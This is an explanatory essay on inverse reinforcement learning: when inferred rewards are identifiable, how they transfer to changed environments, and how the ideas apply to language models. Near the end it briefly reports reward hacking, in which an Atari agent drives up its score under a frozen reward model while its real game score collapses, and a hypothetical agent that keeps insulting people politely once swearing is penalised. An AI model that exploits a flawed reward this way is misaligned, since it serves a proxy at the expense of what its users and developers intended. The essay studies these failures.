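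The equations can be used to partly check whether the demonstrators share a reward. For 10 states and 5 actions, two policies supply 80 independent numbers, while a shared reward has 49 unknowns once the constant is set aside. That leaves 31 numbers that must agree with the rest, and if they don't, the demonstrators can't share a reward under the assumed model. But this check can miss a difference in preferences. In the two-state world, suppose the demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 has rewards of 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, and so heads for B 73 percent of the time. An observer who assumes a common reward solves $0.9 - 0.4D = 1$ and gets $D = -0.25$. The observer then concludes that both demonstrators slightly prefer to be at A but enjoy heading for B, which fits all the data but is wrong about both.

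One reply is to include the circumstances in the state. A driver can then have one reward for "motorway, on holiday" and another for "motorway, late for work", and a single fixed function covers both. This preserves the assumption of a fixed reward but loses much of the evidence, because the learner can no longer use the driver's behaviour on holiday to infer the reward for driving to work. Amin and colleagues compromise by letting the known part of the reward vary while the unknown part stays fixed. This suits lasting concerns such as safety or honesty better than moods. If the unknown part changes, the learner may already have discarded the new reward, and the bound on surprises no longer applies.

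The objection is weaker when the environments differ only slightly and the same person acts in all of them within a short time, as when a psychologist moves one wall of a maze. But the equations are also most sensitive to errors under these conditions, as the example with the 1 percent failures showed. Environments that differ more provide stronger evidence about a shared reward, but make it less certain that the person's reward has stayed the same.

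## What happens when the inferred reward is reused

Even after using all the available evidence, an observer may still have to pick one of several rewards that fit it. Whether a wrong pick does harm depends on how the observer uses the reward.

In the two-state world, a reward of 1 for pressing "switch" at A or "stay" at B, and 0 for anything else, fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. An agent that starts at A and maximises this reward in the same world therefore behaves just like the demonstrator and earns the full 9 under the true rewards of 0 and 1.

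If the two buttons swap effects, "switch" leaves the agent in place and "stay" moves it. An agent that starts at A and follows the inferred reward then presses "switch" forever and never leaves. It earns 0 under the true reward, while the best policy, pressing "stay" once and then "switch" forever, earns 9. The agent can't notice the failure from the inferred reward, which still adds up to 10.

### Which uses tolerate which ambiguity

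Skalse and colleagues turn this into a general test. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that takes the true reward and returns what the observer would see with unlimited data, such as the demonstrator's policy. They treat a use as a function $g$ that takes a reward and returns what the observer wants from it, such as the best policy in some environment. The data are sufficient for the use if, for every pair of rewards,

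$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In words, if the data can't distinguish two rewards, the difference between them must not matter for the intended use. The reward for being at B and the reward for pressing the demonstrator's buttons produce the same behaviour in the original world, so they pass this test if the observer wants the best policy there. They fail it for finding the best policy after the swap, because that policy depends on which reward is used.

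Applied to the data sources that Skalse and colleagues study, the test gives these results for unlimited data and a correct model of the person:

| Data from one environment | Best policy in the same environment | Ranking of all policies in the same environment | Best policy in a changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly optimal policy, with all ties shown | Yes | No | No |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy | Yes | Yes | No |
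| Error-free comparisons of recordings | Not if transitions are random | No | No |
| Noisy comparisons of recordings of any length | Yes | Yes | Only if no new transitions become possible |

Error-free comparisons do badly because they reveal only the order of someone's preferences. Someone who always prefers the beach to the shops and the shops to the office might or might not give up the shops for a coin toss between the beach and the office. Noisy comparisons of recordings as short as a single step determine the reward of every transition that can occur. That reward would still be right if buttons that already failed sometimes became less reliable. It wouldn't carry over to the swap, because each button would then have an outcome it never had before.

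Skalse and colleagues show that anything computed from an object leaves at least as much ambiguity about the reward as the object itself, so no method that infers the reward from $Q$ can remove an ambiguity that $Q$ leaves. Combining two data sources helps if each can distinguish some rewards that the other can't. But most sources leave similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, so Skalse and colleagues expect collecting data in several environments to help more.

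### How small a change is enough?

Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned in one environment can be completely wrong in a similar one when the reward may depend on where the agent ends up. For any choice of average rewards where the transitions have changed, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives those averages in the new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* strengthens this result by showing that, even if the transitions differ only slightly and only for one action in one state, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include pairs that rank the new environment's policies in nearly or exactly opposite orders. The same holds if the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes.

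Suppose the observer infers the true rewards of 0 and 1, plus a penalty of 10,000 for pressing "switch" at A and failing to move. The button never fails in the original world, so the penalty doesn't affect how well the inferred reward fits the observed behaviour. If the button fails one time in a hundred in a new world, each press incurs an average penalty of 100 points, while reaching B earns at most 10. The agent therefore stays at A forever and loses almost 9 points of true reward.

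The example depends on an enormous penalty. If all rewards were limited to between −1 and 1, a press would subtract at most 0.01 and the agent would still go to B. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) considers bounded rewards that depend only on the state and action. It proves that, for a soft-optimal demonstrator, the loss in a new environment is small if the inferred reward fits well and the transitions have changed only a little. The bound on this loss grows with the square of the largest distance between two candidate rewards. The pessimistic and optimistic theorems are therefore compatible, and which one is relevant depends on whether the observer has a good reason to exclude enormous rewards.

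This result allows a small loss, and guaranteeing no loss is much harder. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) examines when every reward that fits leads to exactly the same behaviour under all nearby transitions and any limits on what the agent may do. For soft-optimal demonstrators, this happens only if all the rewards that fit equal the true one up to a constant. It never happens with one demonstrator, more than one state and no restriction on the reward.

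They also found that limits on behaviour hide information about the reward. Suppose a soft-optimal commuter with $\sigma = 1$ values the motorway at 2 and the side road at 0. The commuter would take the motorway on 88 percent of days, but a permit limits this to 75 percent. An observer who doesn't know about the permit infers that the values differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ instead of 2, and wrongly predicts that the commuter won't use the motorway more if the permit rule is abolished. An observer who knows about the permit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10.

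### Two environments that are different enough

An observer can identify a reward up to a constant from two demonstrators in different environments if those environments satisfy the rank condition of Rolland and colleagues. The condition assumes that the observer knows both policies perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show how badly it can mislead an observer whose inferred reward fits the demonstrations only approximately.

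In their example, two soft-optimal demonstrators share a reward of 0 at A and 1 at B. In the first environment, an agent lands at A 75 percent of the time whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25 percent of the time, except that one action at A raises this chance by a small amount $\beta$. Neither demonstrator has much control over where it lands, so both act almost at random. The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero, yet the exact opposite of the true reward explains the first demonstrator's behaviour perfectly and the second's almost perfectly.

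Now put an agent with the opposite reward in a world where it can stay at A or move to B for good. It clings to A and loses 4.81 points on average, out of about 16 that the best policy would get, counting the entropy bonus. (The paper's formula for this last world seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it lets the agent leave B but not stay at A, and the loss would be only about 1.1.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. The rewards that fit one demonstrator form a flat surface, and the true reward lies where the two surfaces meet. If they cross at a wide angle, a small error in either one moves the crossing only slightly. If they are nearly parallel, it can move a long way. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the most that either demonstrator falls short of optimal under the inferred reward. The loss in any new environment is then at most

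$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma_{\mathcal R}\,\sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma_{\mathcal R}$ are constants that depend on the problem. The angle $\theta$ is the second smallest between the surfaces, because the smallest is always zero: adding a constant to the reward never changes either demonstrator's behaviour. When $\theta$ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

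The constants make this guarantee very weak. For two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, $\sigma = 1$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by more than $10^{16}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and apply to the worst case.

Their experiments are more encouraging. They inferred a reward from two demonstrators on a windy grid, one with wind from the north and one with wind from the east, using between a thousand and a million recordings of each. They then tested the reward under a south wind, and on a calm grid where each button made the move that a different button used to make, a four-button version of the button swap. In both tests the agent lost less when the training winds were stronger, because stronger winds made the two training environments differ more.

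*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the learner choose where the demonstrator performs next from a fixed list of environments. The learner first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where the best behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward it still knows poorly. For example, if the reward depends only on the state, behaviour in an environment where actions have no effect reveals nothing about the reward, so the learner has no reason to choose that environment.

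After $n$ rounds, the largest loss in any listed environment shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. A longer list doesn't change this rate, but it makes the first phase take longer. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows the demonstrator's noise level. Within the list, the learner doesn't need to know parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any of those environments. Outside the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects.

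### Adversarial IRL and rewards that ignore the buttons

An earlier approach tried to get a transferable reward from one environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from a learner's, while the learner improves until the classifier can't tell them apart. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

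$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a|s)\, e^{-f(s,a,s')}},$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's policy. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best possible estimate is one half everywhere, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. This is the "trivial" reward again, and it mostly pays an agent for copying.

Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

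Since $g$ depends only on the state, it can't reward a button press, so $h$ has to account for the rest of $f$. They show that with deterministic transitions and a true reward that depends only on the state, $g$ recovers the true reward and $h$ the demonstrator's values, each up to a constant. In the two-state world with $\sigma = 1$, $f$ at A is −1.24 for "stay" and −0.34 for "switch". Subtracting the shaping term, with values of 12.41 at A and 13.41 at B, leaves a reward of 0 for both buttons. An agent that maximises $g$ therefore still reaches B after the swap.

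The state-only reward was tested in three kinds of changed environment. In one, made up of random 16-state problems with new transitions, it led to optimal behaviour, while a reward that could also depend on the action did only slightly better than acting at random. In another, a maze whose open passage moved from the left to the right, only an agent trained on the state-only reward consistently reached the goal. The other methods had learned to reward the old route, which was now blocked.

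The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. The researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new gait. By optimising the inferred state-only reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, less than half the 316 scored by an agent trained on the true reward. A copied policy scored −59.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On a standard running task with a simulated cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840, possibly because the task's true reward depends on more than the state.

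Fu and colleagues' main theorem is also too broad. They claim that if chains of links connect all the states, a state-only reward that fits in one environment works in every other. Cao and colleagues give the same condition for deterministic transitions, and the proof is right in that case. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's first environment is a counterexample when transitions are random. Every state there can lead to both A and B, so the states are linked. But the actions make no difference, so the true reward and its opposite fit equally well. Kang's condition, that the actions must differ enough in where they lead, excludes this case.

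*oIRL* (2020), which extends the method to skills that last several steps, says adversarial methods have had "some success" in separating rewards from the environment. That seems fair, because the separation comes from assuming that the demonstrator's reward doesn't depend on its actions, and behaviour in a single environment may not be able to disprove that assumption.

### Inferring the reward behind a language model

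A language model is an unusual subject for IRL because nobody can change what its actions do. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition adds that token to the text. The model computes a probability for each possible token and samples from those probabilities. It is therefore soft-optimal for a reward equal to the logarithm of the chosen token's probability, whatever its developers trained it to do.

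Without discounting, the output probabilities of a soft-optimal model with known $\sigma$ still determine how much more total reward one response gets than another response to the same prompt. This is because adding tokens never turns two different texts into the same text, and the shaping terms cancel over a complete response. If one response has a probability of 60 percent and another 20 percent, their total rewards differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ when $\sigma = 1$. The probabilities don't determine how the total is divided among the tokens, or whether a response to one prompt gets more reward than a response to a different prompt.

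But this difference may not be the one the developers trained for. Developers often start from an existing model and maximise a reward minus a penalty for moving away from that model. If the penalty has weight $b$ and training reaches the optimum, the probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/b\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. If the starting model already gave the two answers 60 and 20 percent, the training reward for both was the same. If it gave them 20 and 60 percent, the first answer got $2.2b$ more. Someone who sees only the final model can't distinguish these cases, since the outputs are identical.

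Training also often stops short of the optimum. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) uses the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward that trains an agent and the reward that perfect IRL would recover from its behaviour. The gap can arise when the agent explores too little or training stalls. So even an observer who makes no mistakes may recover a different reward from the one the developers used. The recovered reward may predict the model's behaviour better than the original does, but it may be less useful for finding out what the developers rewarded.

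One way to check an inferred reward is to test whether it correctly ranks outputs held out from the fitting, much as Kim and colleagues scored correct tool calls against wrong ones. Passing this check shows that the reward works on similar outputs, but not that it is the right reward. Suppose developers trained a model to avoid insults, and in the test data 99 percent of insults contain a swear word and no other outputs do. A reward that penalises swear words will rank almost every pair correctly. But an agent trained on that reward can stop swearing and keep insulting people politely. Insults without swear words, which were 1 percent of the insults in the test data, would then be all of the agent's insults.

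Observers of language models have one advantage over observers of animals or drivers. If they can read the model's probabilities, they can look up how likely it is to give any response, including one it has never produced. So they can write polite insults and check whether the model avoids those too. This gives much stronger evidence than another thousand ordinary outputs, because the two candidate rewards score polite insults differently.

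### Acting on an uncertain reward

Leike and colleagues warn that if a learned reward captures most but not all of what the user wants, an AI system optimising it may find a solution that scores well but that the user would reject. They reproduce an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which a new agent trained on a frozen reward model for an Atari game. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. A reward that ranks ordinary behaviour correctly may rank unusual behaviour badly, and a strong optimiser searches for whatever scores highest, even if it is unusual.

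One answer is to keep the uncertainty instead of picking a single reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent could defer to a person or avoid risks when its uncertainty is large. In the two-state world, suppose an agent considers it equally likely that the demonstrator valued being at B and that it valued pressing its usual buttons. After the swap, starting from A, the agent's options are:

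| Policy | Total if being at B matters | Total if the button presses matter |
|---|---|---|
| Press "switch" forever | 0 | 10 |
| Press "stay" once, then "switch" forever | 9 | 0 |
| Press "stay" forever | 4.7 | 4.7 |

An agent that maximises the average presses "switch" forever, for an average of 5, and may get nothing. One that maximises the worst case presses "stay" forever, moves back and forth between A and B, and gets 4.7 either way. If the agent can ask the demonstrator which reward is right, it gets 9 or 10, an average of 9.5. Asking is therefore worth up to 4.5 points. It may also take little effort, since people can often say what they want more easily than demonstrate it. Leike and colleagues give the example of telling a robot to make coffee at eight every morning, instead of making it oneself for several days while the robot watches.

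Caution works well here because the agent considers only two rewards and one of them is true. If it considered every reward that fits the behaviour, including those with huge penalties for outcomes that never occurred, any button whose effect had changed might be disastrous, and the agent would have to ask about each one or do nothing. To be useful, a cautious agent needs an assumption that excludes such rewards but not the true one. For example, an agent that had considered only rewards for button presses would be certain of its reward after the swap, and would press "switch" forever without asking.

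Leike and colleagues also warned in 2018 that the uncertainty estimates of deep neural networks weren't reliable enough for unfamiliar inputs. This is a serious limitation because the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour are most likely to diverge in unfamiliar situations.
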